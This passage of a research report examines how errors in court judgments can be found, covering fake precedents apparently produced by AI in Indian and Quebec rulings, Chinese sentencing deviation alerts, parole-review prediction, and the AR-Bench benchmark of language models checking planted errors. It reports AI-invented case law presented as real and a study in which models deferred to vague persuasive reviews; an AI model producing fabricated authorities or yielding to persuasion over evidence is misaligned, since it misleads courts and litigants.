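The defendants went to the Supreme Court of India. In February, two judges took a much harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), saying that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error. They barred the trial court from acting on the lawyer's report while the case was pending, and asked the government's two most senior lawyers and the Bar Council, which regulates the legal profession, to respond.

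In July, the same two judges set aside the tribunal's August 2024 decision in the insolvency case with the six citations. The losing side had first appealed to the appeal tribunal, which listed all six citations in its own decision without noticing anything wrong. The losing side's lawyer first pointed out in the Supreme Court that they were fake or contained invented paragraphs. The bank on the other side said that its lawyers had never cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

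The Quebec case is less clear. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a decision of the province's Superior Court cited cases that did not exist. *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, National, identifies the decision as a judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment includes fake case law from the Supreme Court of Canada, but nobody has confirmed that AI produced it. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the report added to the urgency of the Quebec courts' work on guidelines for judges' use of generative AI, which they issued in September.

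In each of the American and Indian cases, lawyers for a party found the errors by comparing the decision with the cases or records it cited. They had a strong reason to look and the skill to do it. A defendant without a lawyer might not notice an invented precedent, and the winning side has little reason to report one. National similarly points out that counts of fake citations in Canada include only the ones that judges and other decision-makers notice and write about. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is.

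Checking every citation by hand would take a lot of work. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court's judges worried about the burden on courts if they had to verify each judgment that a lawyer cited. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) reports that India's chief justice, Surya Kant, has said AI is already creating extra work for court staff who have to verify citations. This workload is a good reason to automate the lookup, which only requires a program to compare text and references.

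### Whether an invented authority makes the decision wrong

Citing a fake precedent is certainly an error, but the decision may still be right, because a judge can state a correct rule and support it with a case that does not exist. Courts disagree about what should happen then.

Tilhari thought the result should depend on the law. He examined the rules on reports like the one in the land dispute and found that real precedents supported the trial judge. Such a report is only evidence, and the defendants could still challenge it at trial. He therefore upheld her decision. He would have set it aside if she had stated the wrong rule, or had misapplied the right one because of the fake cases.

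The Supreme Court rejected this approach in the insolvency case. It held that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the result. The judges sent the case back to the tribunal without expressing an opinion on who should win.

Both approaches have merit. Tilhari's approach spares the parties from arguing again about a point that the judge got right. But it leaves a higher court to supply the real authorities that the first judge did not find, and gives other judges less reason to check their citations. The Supreme Court's approach protects trust in the process and is easy to apply. But it mostly burdens the parties, who in this case had to start again almost two years after the original decision, although the fake citations were not their fault.

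A Quebec court has given weight to how important fake cases were to an arbitrator's decision. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) reports that the court annulled the decision after finding that the fake cases were central to his reasoning. The court also found that he had in effect left the drafting of his reasons to a third party. This case is separate from the one La Presse reported.

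The disagreement affects how much a citation check can accomplish. Under the Supreme Court's rule, confirming that the judge relied on a fake precedent is enough to show that the decision cannot stand. Under Tilhari's, someone must also work out what the law is and whether the judge applied it correctly, which is much closer to reviewing the judge's reasoning than to looking up a reference.

### Contradictions and missing findings

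Some errors can be found by reading the judgment alone. Suppose a judge decides on a prison term of 36 months and reduces it by a third because the defendant pleaded guilty. The result should be 24 months, but the order imposes 30. A careful reader can find this contradiction, and so can a program if it extracts the right numbers.

The contradiction does not show which part is wrong. The judge may have made a mistake in the order, or may have meant to reduce the term by a sixth and written "a third" in the reasons. In a draft, the judge can correct the mistake. After the court has issued the judgment, the lawyers may have to argue about which part is wrong, and the answer changes the prison term by six months.

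Most contradictions are less clear-cut than this. A court may accept a witness's account in one paragraph and make a finding in another that can be true only if the witness lied. No rule about numbers will detect that. A checker has to follow the argument, which is why language models are attractive for this work.

Missing findings are even harder to spot, because the reader has to know what should be there. If the defendant argued self-defence and the judge never dealt with it, the judgment may still read perfectly well. Someone can find the omission by comparing the judgment with the defence lawyer's arguments. Shanghai's planned check for judgments that leave out those arguments could catch the simplest cases, but it might miss a judgment that mentions an argument without answering it.

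It also matters whether the point needed an answer. Judges do not have to discuss every weak argument at length, and an appeal court may uphold a decision despite a gap in the reasons, as it did in Gordon's case. A flag for a missing finding is therefore most useful if it identifies the argument the judge left out and explains how that argument could have changed the result.

### Choices within a range

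The fixed-rule check cannot determine whether a lawful fine is reasonable. For an offence involving 20,000 yuan, a fine of 95,000 yuan is within the limit, but it might be fair for a rich defendant who organised the offence and far too harsh for a poor one who played a small part. Two judges could also disagree about the fine for either defendant without one of them being wrong.

To assess the fine, a checker needs information about the offender, the offence and how courts have treated similar cases. The judgment will contain some of this, but usually only what the judge thought important. If the judge overlooked the offender's illness, a checker that reads only the judgment will miss it too.

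A system can compare a fine with those in similar cases and raise a deviation alert if it is unusual, but a lawyer who knows the case still has to decide whether the difference is large enough for an appeal court to intervene.

### Facts that the judgment does not reveal

Factual errors are the hardest to see because the rest of the judgment may follow correctly from them. In the invented fine case, a judge who wrongly believed the sum was 30,000 yuan could still cite the right article, choose a lawful fine and explain it well.

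Some factual errors are easy to find if the case file is available. The New Jersey opinion attributed words to the defendants and cited sources for them, so a program could have searched those sources and reported that the words were not there. In Mississippi, a program could have compared the people named in the order with those in the court's record. These checks are much like searching an earlier case to see whether a quotation attributed to it was invented.

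Checks against the case file test only whether the judge reported the file accurately. The file may itself be wrong, or contain two accounts that cannot both be true. If one witness says the defendant was at the scene and another says he was at home, searching the text will not show who is telling the truth. Someone has to weigh the evidence, and the answer may depend on how the witnesses responded to questions or on evidence nobody has found yet.

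In the Andhra Pradesh case, the defendants originally complained that the lawyer who inspected the land had colluded with the plaintiffs and ignored the High Court's instruction to take a government surveyor with him. This complaint was unrelated to the four fake precedents that attracted attention. A citation check would have found those in seconds, but it would not have helped to decide whether a surveyor was there, which depends on the lawyer's report, the surveyor's records and what the lawyer says under cross-examination.

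A judge may also rely on evidence that should not have been admitted, such as a confession that the police obtained by threats. An appeal court can decide afresh whether the law allows such a confession, since that is a legal question, but whether the police made the threats is a question of fact. If the judgment records only that the defendant confessed, the checker needs the interview recording, or at least the defence's objection to the confession, even to know that there is a problem.

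### What to automate first

Breaches of fixed rules and wrong citations are the best errors to look for first. The rules are clear, a program can apply them to every judgment, and a person can usually confirm a flag quickly by looking at the statute or the cited case. The same is true of misquotations and simple contradictions in numbers. These checks should run on the final draft, while the judge can still correct it, and should be hard to skip.

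Comparing the judgment with the case file comes next. Much of this is also simple, such as checking names, dates, charges and quotations, but the court has to give the program access to the file. A person must then decide what each difference means.

For discretionary choices and disputed evidence, software can find relevant passages and point out what is unusual, but a person with the whole file has to decide whether there is an error. The same is true of a missing finding, unless the gap is obvious.

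A court that starts with the easy checks may correct hundreds of fines and citations and conclude that its judgments are now sound, even though it has not looked for faulty reasoning. The altered judgment in the taxi driver's case could pass all of these checks, with a punishment inside the range for dangerous driving and citations to real articles, and still leave out a crime.

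## Comparing a sentence with those in similar cases

Checking a sentence against a fixed rule can show that it is outside the legal range, but that range is often wide. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Sentencing in Chinese Criminal Justice* (Shi, 2022) points out that rape without aggravating circumstances carries three to ten years in prison in China. Deviation alerts use similar cases and are meant to find sentences that are lawful but unusual.

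Chinese courts began experimenting with these alerts after the Supreme People's Court ended the practice of having senior judges approve their colleagues' judgments before they were issued. It wanted to protect judges from interference, but worried that they would then decide similar cases differently. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* describes an early replacement, an "abnormal judgment warning" that went automatically to the judge's superiors. Courts used it mainly for criminal sentences. The Supreme People's Court encouraged such warnings in its 2022 guidance on AI, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

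### From the case file to the alert

The Jiangsu platform belongs to the province's High People's Court. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, it automatically takes material from the case file, calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences, and issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. It also recommends similar cases, supplies legal references, helps with sentencing and corrects errors. The school doesn't give the formula or the threshold.

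Suppose a court has convicted a man of fraud. The software first collects the facts that affect his sentence, such as the sum he took, whether he confessed and whether he repaid the victims. Some systems extract these facts from the documents, while in others the judge selects them from a list.

The software can then predict a sentence by applying the official sentencing guidelines as a formula. Little Judge Bao, a commercial system that Shi describes, starts with a baseline for the offence, adds time for aggravating circumstances and takes off a percentage for mitigating ones. In Shi's example, the baseline is 66 to 69 months, and a large sum of money adds one month. The system then takes off 60% for a guilty plea, a confession and compensation, which leaves 27 to 28 months.

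The guidelines in this example allow any reduction from 0 to 60%, and the system applies the maximum. A judge who took off 30% would arrive at 47 to 49 months, which is 75% more than the system recommends but still within the guidelines. Little Judge Bao lets its users change the percentage, but a system that raised alerts based on a fixed 60% would flag this judge for a lawful choice.

The other way to predict a sentence is to train a model on past judgments instead of writing a formula. The model learns which facts and phrases tend to go with longer or shorter sentences, and applies these patterns to the new case.

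In the fraud case, the model predicts 36 months and the judge imposes 54. The difference is 18 months, or 50% of the prediction. The threshold is 30%, so the system raises an alert.

A senior judge opens the file and finds that the man has a serious earlier conviction, which the software did not extract. With that conviction included, the model might have predicted 48 months. The gap would then have been 12.5%, and there would have been no alert. The table shows both calculations and two further invented cases.

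| Case | Predicted sentence | Actual sentence | Gap | Alert at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, earlier conviction missed | 36 months | 54 months | 50% | Yes |
| The same fraud, earlier conviction included | 48 months | 54 months | 12.5% | No |
| A minor offence | 3 months | 4 months | 33% | Yes |
| A very serious offence | 120 months | 150 months | 25% | No |

The last two rows show a weakness of using the same percentage threshold for every case. An extra month triggers an alert for the minor offence, but an extra two and a half years does not trigger one for the serious offence. A court could reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for short and long sentences.

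Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on the law behind AI-assisted sentencing, also criticises these alerts for comparing only the final sentences, which does not show what caused the gap. In the fraud case, a list of the facts the software had extracted would have helped the senior judge more than the figure of 50%, because the judge could have seen that the earlier conviction was missing.

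### The case for consistency

If two people with similar histories commit similar crimes, and one gets twice the sentence because he had a different judge, he has good reason to complain. But he may never find out, because his own judgment can look reasonable and neither he nor his judge has read thousands of others. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), an official-style survey of technology in Chinese courts, justifies deviation warnings on the grounds that one judge can know only a limited number of cases.

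Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and causing a serious traffic accident. The judge's identity explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, and only a few departed from it markedly.

*Judicial Disparity, Deviation, and Departures from Sentencing Guidelines*, a study of Hong Kong, attributes about 8% to 10% of the deviation in sentence length to differences between judges. Hong Kong's guideline ranges are wide enough that judges seldom go outside them, so a check that looked only for sentences outside the range would miss most of these differences, which comparing similar cases could reveal.

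These results give good reason to look at patterns, but they also mean that most of the variation has other causes. Wu therefore recommends focusing on the few judges whose sentences are far from the collective pattern, especially those who differ from it for several offences. This is sensible because one long fraud sentence may have a good explanation in the file, but it is harder to explain why a judge's sentences for fraud, theft and robbery are all unusually long, although even that pattern does not show which of the sentences are wrong.

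Chinese scholars disagree about how similar the sentences in similar cases need to be. Li Rong and Hu Ze'en (2025), in *量刑同案同判的超规范性认识及其实践指向*, argue that the sentences must meet a stricter standard of similarity, and that classifying the cases in the same way and applying the same law is not enough. Zhou Shaohua (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, argues that no two cases are identical and that some differences make the result fairer. Zhou considers a difference unjustified when the punishment is no longer in proportion to the crime. A prediction system cannot judge proportionality by measuring the gap between sentences, but the person who reads its alert can make that judgment.

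Courts can also give judges information about similar cases without raising alerts. Cai Xilei's *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* (2023) describes systems in countries including Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Japan that let judges search for similar past cases, see how the sentences were distributed and read the facts behind them. Cai believes these systems helped to make sentencing more balanced. But Wang says early systems in Canada, Australia and Scotland were shelved, partly because judges preferred guidance from appeal courts.

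The quality of the search matters too. Some of the Chinese judges interviewed for The Diplomat's article complained that the "similar" cases were not similar enough to be useful. A judge can notice this by reading the cases, but not if the tool shows only a predicted sentence of, say, 36 months.

### Testing the method on 460,486 judgments

*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* applied this kind of comparison to 460,486 Chinese criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. It used the facts and the court's reasons from each judgment to predict the length of the sentence.

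They compared four kinds of neural network, a type of model that learns from examples. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps track of what came earlier, and a BiLSTM does this in both directions. A TextCNN detects short, informative phrases. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates each word to the others in the text.

The researchers then calculated what they call a heterogeneity index for each charge:

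heterogeneity index = median absolute prediction error for the charge ÷ median sentence for the charge

The index is the median absolute prediction error divided by the median sentence. The absolute prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual sentences, regardless of which is longer. The median is the middle value when the figures are in order. If the median theft sentence is 10 months and the median error is 2 months, the index is 0.2. If the median robbery sentence is 60 months and the median error is 12 months, the index is also 0.2. Dividing by the median sentence makes it possible to compare charges that usually lead to short sentences with those that usually lead to long ones.

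Three charges scored highest: producing or distributing obscene materials for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds. The researchers conclude that sentences for these charges are the most likely to deviate.

A closer statistical analysis of misappropriation cases estimated the effect of each factor separately. As expected, defendants who confessed received shorter sentences, and larger sums led to longer ones. But the effect of using the money for business was inconsistent with the official interpretation of the law. This finding may be more useful to a court than the ranking, because it identifies a specific question on which judges might need guidance.

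The index cannot identify individual wrong sentences, because it gives each charge a single score. It can also miss rare but serious errors. If 95 out of 100 sentences for a charge matched the prediction exactly and the other five were twice as long as predicted, the median error would be zero. The charge would get the lowest possible score, even though five people might be serving double the proper sentence.

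The researchers also selected two representative deviating cases and used legal experts' analysis to judge whether the method had identified them correctly. This is the right kind of check, because the experts looked at the law and the facts instead of assuming the prediction was correct. But to estimate how often the method is right, the experts would need to read a random sample of flagged judgments rather than two selected cases.

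### Why a gap is not an error

A high index can mean that judges are inconsistent, but it can also mean that the charge covers a wide range of acts. Someone who hides a brother from the police for one night and someone who helps a murderer leave the country may both have harboured an offender, but their sentences should be very different. If the model cannot distinguish the two cases well, it may predict a sentence somewhere in between and be wrong about both.

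Even a common offence can have too many variations for a good comparison. In *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, Bai Jianjun (2016) studied more than 140,000 cases of causing a serious traffic accident. The sentencing factors included the number of deaths and injuries, the driver's share of the blame and whether the driver fled. These factors could in theory combine in more than 200,000 ways, and over 8,000 combinations occurred. That is an average of about 17 cases per combination, and many must have had far fewer.

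Bai also measured how far these factors determined the sentence, and the figure was 30.5% at first. It rose to 51.1% when he narrowed the discretion allowed for each factor, and to 73.4% when he also limited how scattered the sample was. He presents this as a way to make sentencing more predictable. The results also give reason to be cautious about trusting an alert. Much of the variation in real sentences may have nothing to do with the factors in the model, and the best result came from a less varied set of cases than a court receives.

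The model may also be out of date. Shi notes that a system can use only the factors in its database, and that it takes time to add new ones that courts start to consider. Until then, a judge who correctly considers a new factor may get an alert, while one who ignores it does not.

Any of these problems can produce the same 50% gap as a real mistake, so someone has to read the case to find the cause. They should start with the unusual features of the case, because the prediction is most likely to fail there.

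### When a normal sentence is wrong

A wrong sentence that matches the prediction is harder to notice, because no alert appears. Suppose the judge in the fraud case had also overlooked the earlier conviction and imposed 36 months. Because the judge and the software had made the same mistake, the sentence would match the prediction and look sound. Shanghai's rule for finding overlooked repeat offenders would be a better check here, if it could find the conviction in the court's data.

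The altered judgment in the taxi driver's case, which ignores his punch at the hospital, could go undetected in the same way. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, courts in several parts of China are introducing software that shows the average sentence after the judge selects factors such as the driver's blood alcohol level and the damage. The punch would not be among those factors. In the study of 460,486 judgments, the models' input would include the punch as part of the facts, but it would also include the court's reasons, which name only dangerous driving, so the models might well predict a sentence for that crime alone.

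A comparison based on months can also miss the difference that matters most to the defendant, which is whether they have to go to prison. Shi describes the case of Zhao Chunhua, who ran a stall where people shot at balloons with toy guns. A court convicted her of illegally possessing guns and sentenced her to three and a half years in prison, which Shi considers obviously disproportionate. The appeal court upheld the conviction but changed the sentence to three years with probation. In months, the two sentences differ by only 14%, well below a 30% threshold, even though the appeal meant she no longer had to go to prison.

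Past sentences can also be wrong as a group. Wang gives the example of England after the 2011 disorder, when courts imposed harsher sentences to deter others and the Court of Appeal supported them. A model trained on those sentences would treat their severity as normal, so it would be more likely to flag a judge who returned to the earlier, lighter sentences than one who did not.

Decisions about parole, the early release of prisoners, provide stronger evidence that usual practice can be a poor standard. Laqueur and Copus studied the New York parole board and estimated that it could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, overall or for violent felonies. They also estimated that the board could have eliminated racial disparities in release rates. If they are right, many of the board's refusals were unnecessary. A system that compared each refusal with similar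 past cases would not have flagged most of them.

Sentences can become more consistent without becoming right. Suppose 24 months is the proper sentence for a certain kind of theft, but five judges impose 20, 28, 36, 44 and 52 months, an average of 36. After the court introduces alerts, they impose 32, 34, 36, 38 and 40 months. The average is still 36. The harshest sentence has fallen by a year, which is an improvement, but the two judges who were close to the proper sentence have moved away from it. Wang likewise argues that a narrower spread around the usual sentence is an improvement only if the usual sentence is just.

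### How alerts affect the next model

Alerts can also change the data used to train later models. At a 30% threshold, any sentence above 46.8 months in the fraud case triggers an alert. A judge who thinks 54 months is right may impose 46 instead, especially if judges must justify departures to court leaders, as the University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports.

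The judgment now gives a sentence of 46 months and probably does not mention the alert. When the court trains its next model, that sentence goes into the data as if the judge had chosen it freely. If many judges revise their sentences after an alert, sentences will move closer to the predictions. The new model's predictions will then match judges' sentences more often, and its developers may conclude that it has become more accurate.

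The developers lose information when judges start avoiding the threshold. Before the alerts, a sentence of 54 months showed that a judge who knew the case thought it was more serious than usual. Several such sentences might have revealed a factor that the model was missing. Now the developers cannot tell whether a sentence of 46 months reflects the facts of the case or the judge's wish to avoid an alert.

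Fan Chuanming's *被敞视的法官* supports the first part of this argument. Fan finds that digital supervision in Chinese courts lets supervisors see judges' work throughout the case, and argues that it tends to make judgments uniform only in form. The effect on later models follows from how developers train them, although its size would depend on how often judges change their sentences because of alerts.

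A court could measure how much the prediction influences a judge by recording the sentence the judge had in mind before seeing it. The court could also mark the judgments that received an alert, so that developers could leave them out of the training data or study them separately. Otherwise, the model may be trained on sentences it influenced, and an early mistake can gradually become the normal sentence.

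### Selecting past decisions for reconsideration

Prediction can help people decide which past decisions to look at again. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for California's parole hearings. "Recon" is short for the approach's two steps, reconnaissance and reconsideration.

California's parole board holds about 6,000 hearings a year. A commissioner questions the prisoner, decides whether to grant parole and explains why. The board must produce a public transcript of each hearing, and Bell and colleagues collected 35,105 of them. The state governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of refusals, so a prisoner who is wrongly refused is much less likely to have the decision reviewed.

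In the first step, software reads the transcripts and turns them into a table. It might record fifty facts about each hearing, such as the crime, the time served, the rehabilitation programmes the prisoner completed and the result. Researchers can then study which factors seem to influence the board. This may reveal a problem with the whole system, such as racial bias, that would not be visible in one case.

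The second step is to look for individual decisions that differ from those in similar cases. One technique is to find a case's "nearest neighbours", the cases most like it on a chosen set of factors. Suppose the software finds twenty prisoners with very similar crimes, prison records and release plans, and the board released eighteen and refused two. Someone would then read the two refusals in full. They may be justified, perhaps because a prisoner made a threat at the hearing that the software did not record.

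The list could go to the board's own review unit, an independent auditor or lawyers who want to file appeals. The main advantage over an alert on a draft sentence is that the commissioner decides without seeing a prediction, so the original decision remains the commissioner's own and developers can still learn from it. Some feedback loop remains, though the influence is less direct. Commissioners could learn which decisions tend to end up on the list, and decisions that the board changes would enter later data.

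Bell and colleagues say the most fundamental challenge for their approach is that it could preserve existing injustices. *Project recon*, later work on the same hearings, found racial disparities in the quality of prisoners' legal representation and in how much of a voice they had at the hearing. Both factors helped to predict whether the board would grant parole, even after accounting for the facts of the case. If the prisoners in the most similar cases also had poor lawyers, the board may have refused them parole too, and the refusal being checked will not look unusual.

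Both steps are therefore needed. The study of the whole system can show that prisoners with poor lawyers are at a disadvantage, and reviewers can then look at those prisoners' cases even if no individual refusal stands out. Reviewers also need to compare the results with the law. California law requires the board to "normally" grant parole unless the prisoner poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. In 2019, the board scheduled 6,061 hearings and granted parole in 1,184 cases, or about one in five. Some hearings may not have gone ahead, and many refusals may have been right, but a list of unusual decisions cannot show whether the board applies the legal test correctly in the usual ones.

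## Finding faulty reasoning with a language model

Unlike a deviation alert, a language model can check the court's reasons against the facts and the law. AR-Bench, the collection of Chinese criminal judgments that includes the taxi driver's case, tests how well models do this. Li and colleagues published it in January 2026 with results for 14 models, most of them from late 2025.

### The judgments and the three tasks

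The judgments come from China Judgments Online, the courts' public website. Li and colleagues started with an existing dataset, added other judgments, removed duplicates and corrected faulty labels. They left out cases with more than one defendant because these are more complex to review. Of the 8,700 judgments in the final collection, 7,158 contain an error that the team inserted on purpose, and the other 1,542 are as the courts wrote them.

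In the first task, error detection, the model receives the facts, the reasons and the order, and must decide whether the judgment contains an error. Its instructions limit it to the charge, the prison term and the fine. It answers only true or false, so it may correctly flag a judgment for some reason other than the planted error.

In the other two tasks, the model is told that the judgment contains an error. In error classification, it has to identify whether the main error is in the charge, the prison term or the fine. In error correction, it is also told the type of error and has to supply the right charge, term or fine. A prosecutor reviewing a real judgment would not be told in advance whether it contained an error, or of what type.

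### Planting the errors

Three graduate students, all co-authors of the paper, prepared the judgments after a prosecutor explained the common types of error to them. The benchmark includes six types of error.

| Planted error | How the team made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | Replaced the reasons, charge, term and fine with those from a similar case about an easily confused crime | Contract fraud became ordinary fraud |
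| Missing charge | Kept one of several charges and took the reasons and order from a similar case with only that charge | The taxi driver's obstruction of official duties disappeared |
| Term outside the legal range | Moved the prison term out of the range that applied | One year for issuing false invoices became six years and two months |
| Sentencing factor ignored | Deleted the factor from the reasons and moved the term towards the opposite end of the range | Six months for money laundering became four years and seven months |
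| Fixed fine outside the range | Changed the fine to a sum outside the limits in the statute | 50,000 yuan for selling fake invoices became 9,077 yuan |
| Proportional fine outside the range | Changed the fine to a sum outside the permitted multiple of the money involved | 160,000 yuan for lending on a bank loan at high interest became 432,171 yuan |

Some types of error are much more common than others. Wrong charges account for 2,971 judgments and missing charges for only 139. The two types of prison-term error account for 2,319 combined, errors in fixed fines for 1,395 and errors in proportional fines for 334. A model could therefore overlook every missing charge, the error in the taxi driver's case, and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

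To create an error in which the court ignored a sentencing factor, the students changed the term according to a formula. If the defendant had a mitigating factor and the original term was in the lower half of the range, they raised the term to between 90% and 100% of the maximum. If there was an aggravating factor and the term was in the upper half, they lowered it to between 100% and 110% of the minimum. In the money-laundering case, where the defendant had turned himself in, the students removed this fact and the article on voluntary surrender from the reasons and made the term nine times as long.

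A judge who really overlooked the surrender might have imposed eight months instead of six. An eight-month sentence would be much harder to notice as an error than one of four years and seven months, and some lawyers would not call it an error at all. The benchmark's prison-term errors are therefore a fairly easy test, at least in the published examples.

In the last example in the table, a bank employee gained 80,000 yuan from the scheme. The law allows a fine of one to five times the gain, so the maximum was 400,000 yuan. The original fine was twice the gain, and the altered one is about 5.4 times. To calculate this, a model has to find the 80,000 yuan gain among facts that also mention loans of millions of yuan.

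### A fraud case with a new charge, reasons, term and fine

The wrong-charge errors are harder because the students replaced almost everything except the facts. In one case, a man in Ying County took a deposit of 8,600 yuan for land he had no right to sell. An acquaintance then asked him to borrow 15,000 yuan against the acquaintance's land certificate. He borrowed 60,000 yuan and handed over only 15,000. He also used 27,000 yuan from another person's loan, promised to repay it, then left the county and changed his contact details.

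In the original judgment, the court convicted the defendant of contract fraud, sentenced him to three years and six months in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. In the altered judgment, he is guilty of ordinary fraud and is sentenced to three years and nine months and fined 80,000 yuan. The new reasons fully support the new order, because they describe a man who concealed the truth to take other people's property and cite the article on ordinary fraud.

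Most simple checks would pass this judgment. According to China Daily's English text of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), contract fraud involving a large sum carries three to ten years in prison, and the old and new terms are both within that range. The new term is 7% longer than the old one, so a deviation alert with a 30% threshold would not flag it.

As in the taxi driver's case, a checker has to go back to the facts to find the error. The man deceived people while agreeing to a sale and taking out loans. Article 224 of the Criminal Law makes it a separate crime to defraud the other party while making or performing a contract. The checker has to know about this crime, see that the facts fit it, and conclude that the court chose the wrong charge.

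If the students had changed only the order, the task would have been much easier. With "contract fraud" still in the reasons but "fraud" in the order, a model could have detected the mismatch by comparing a few words, without understanding either crime.

### How well the models did

Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Max, both from Chinese developers, were best at detecting faulty reasoning, with about 92% accuracy. Qwen3-Max was also best at correcting it, with 74%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 86% on detection and 51% on correction.

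The detection scores are less impressive than they look because about 82% of the judgments in the collection are wrong. A program that flagged every judgment would be right about 82% of the time, and six of the 14 models scored lower than that.

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful measures than accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong judgments that a system flags, and specificity is the share of correct judgments that it doesn't flag. Li and colleagues publish the average of the two, which they call macro-recall. Each measure can be estimated from this average, the accuracy and the share of judgments that are wrong. The estimates in the table could be off by a few percentage points.

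| Model | Detection accuracy | Sensitivity (estimate) | Specificity (estimate) | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 97% | 72% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 93% | 86% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5% | 87% | 91% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 87% | 85% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% | 60% | 94% | 55.7% |
| Farui-Plus (legal) | 48.1% | 39% | 89% | 52.7% |
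| LawLLM-7B (legal) | 26.3% | 11% | 96% | 31.3% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Max have almost the same accuracy, but Kimi-K2-Thinking would wrongly flag about 28 of every 100 correct judgments and Qwen3-Max about 14. In a court where most judgments are correct, that difference would matter far more than it does in AR-Bench.

The two models trained specially for legal work did worst at detection. LawLLM-7B labelled almost every judgment correct. Its small size is only part of the reason, because Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, found many more of the errors. Training on many court documents may teach a model to write like a court without teaching it to find errors in a court's reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

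Correcting an error is harder than detecting one because the model has to supply an answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better at correction on average, although Qwen3-Max, which answers directly, scored highest. The scoring treats the original court's answer as the right one. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping prison terms and fines into intervals, but a model can still lose marks for a lawful term that the court did not choose.

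A prosecutor would want a system that could complete all three tasks in a row. Qwen3-Max scored 92% at detection, 95% at classification and 74% at correction. Li and colleagues did not run the tasks together, but if success at each task were independent, the model would complete all three for about 65% of wrong judgments. The real figure could be higher, since a judgment that is easy to flag may also be easy to correct.

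Models detected errors in charges and prison terms fairly well but did much worse on fines, especially proportional ones. They were good at correcting a wrong charge but poor at restoring a missing one. The weakness with fines matters less, because a simple rule can check them, while no such rule can detect a crime that the court overlooked.

### When faulty reasons agree with a wrong order

Li and colleagues also tested how much the court's reasons help or hinder a model. They gave Qwen3-Max the same kind of judgment in five versions, which all contained the facts and the order but varied in the reasons and statutes.

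| What Qwen3-Max received with the facts and the order | Detection accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 judgments | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 91.8% | 82 | 86.3% |
| Correct reasons | 97.1% | 29 | 97.7% |
| Correct reasons and the statutes they cite | 95.8% | 42 | 97.3% |
| Faulty reasons | 94.6% | 54 | 95.5% |
| Faulty reasons and the statutes they cite | 92.8% | 72 | 94.1% |

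Correct reasons cut Qwen3-Max's detection mistakes by almost two-thirds, while faulty reasons cut them by only about a third.

The drop probably occurs because faulty reasons agree with the wrong order, so the model has to check them against the facts and the law. In the version of the fraud case with correct reasons, the model can find the error by comparing the reasons with the order. Those reasons also contain the right charge, which explains why Qwen3-Max could correct almost every error in that version. Li and colleagues measured the drop but did not test its cause.

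The version with correct reasons resembles a case in which a judge reasons properly but writes the wrong charge in the order by mistake. Such mistakes happen, but a judge who misunderstands the law will usually write reasons that fit the misunderstanding. Li and colleagues call the version with faulty reasons the most realistic of the five, and it matters most for post-judgment review.

The experiment probably covered only errors in the charge, judging by two classification scores. With correct reasons, Qwen3-Max classified 99.97% of the errors accurately, but its macro-F1, the average of the separate scores for each category, was only 49.99 out of 100. This can happen if every error belongs to one category, because a single wrong answer adds a second category with a score of zero, which roughly halves the average.

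The errors in this experiment were most likely wrong charges, since Qwen3-Max corrected a far larger share of them than of errors across the whole benchmark, and wrong charges were among the easiest to correct. If so, the experiment does not show how faulty reasons affect the detection of wrong prison terms or fines.

In this experiment, Qwen3-Max did worse with no reasons than with faulty ones, so hiding the reasons from it would not have helped. Even bad reasons may help a checker by showing which facts the court relied on and which it ignored. A less welcome possibility is that they helped because the students had copied them from other cases.

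A court could instead ask the model to choose a charge from the facts before showing it the reasons, then compare its choice with the court's. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they tested older prediction models that read only the facts. One, LADAN, chose the right charge in 95.7% of cases. However, its macro-F1 was only 52.9, which suggests it did well on common crimes and badly on rare ones.

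Some evidence from scientific peer review suggests that persuasive text can draw a model away from material it could check itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, asked eight newer models to accept or reject 118 scientific papers. For each paper, the models could read the full text, the authors' reply to criticism and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review supported it.

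The models agreed with the three vague reviews in 48% of decisions. Models that read only the paper also disagreed with the conference at times, so the reviews themselves added about 17 percentage points. The effect ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3, and on average it disappeared when the instructions spelled out the model's duties. Reviewing a paper is very different from reviewing a judgment, but the result suggests that the choice of model and the instructions could both affect how far faulty reasons mislead a model.

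### Why adding the statutes did not help

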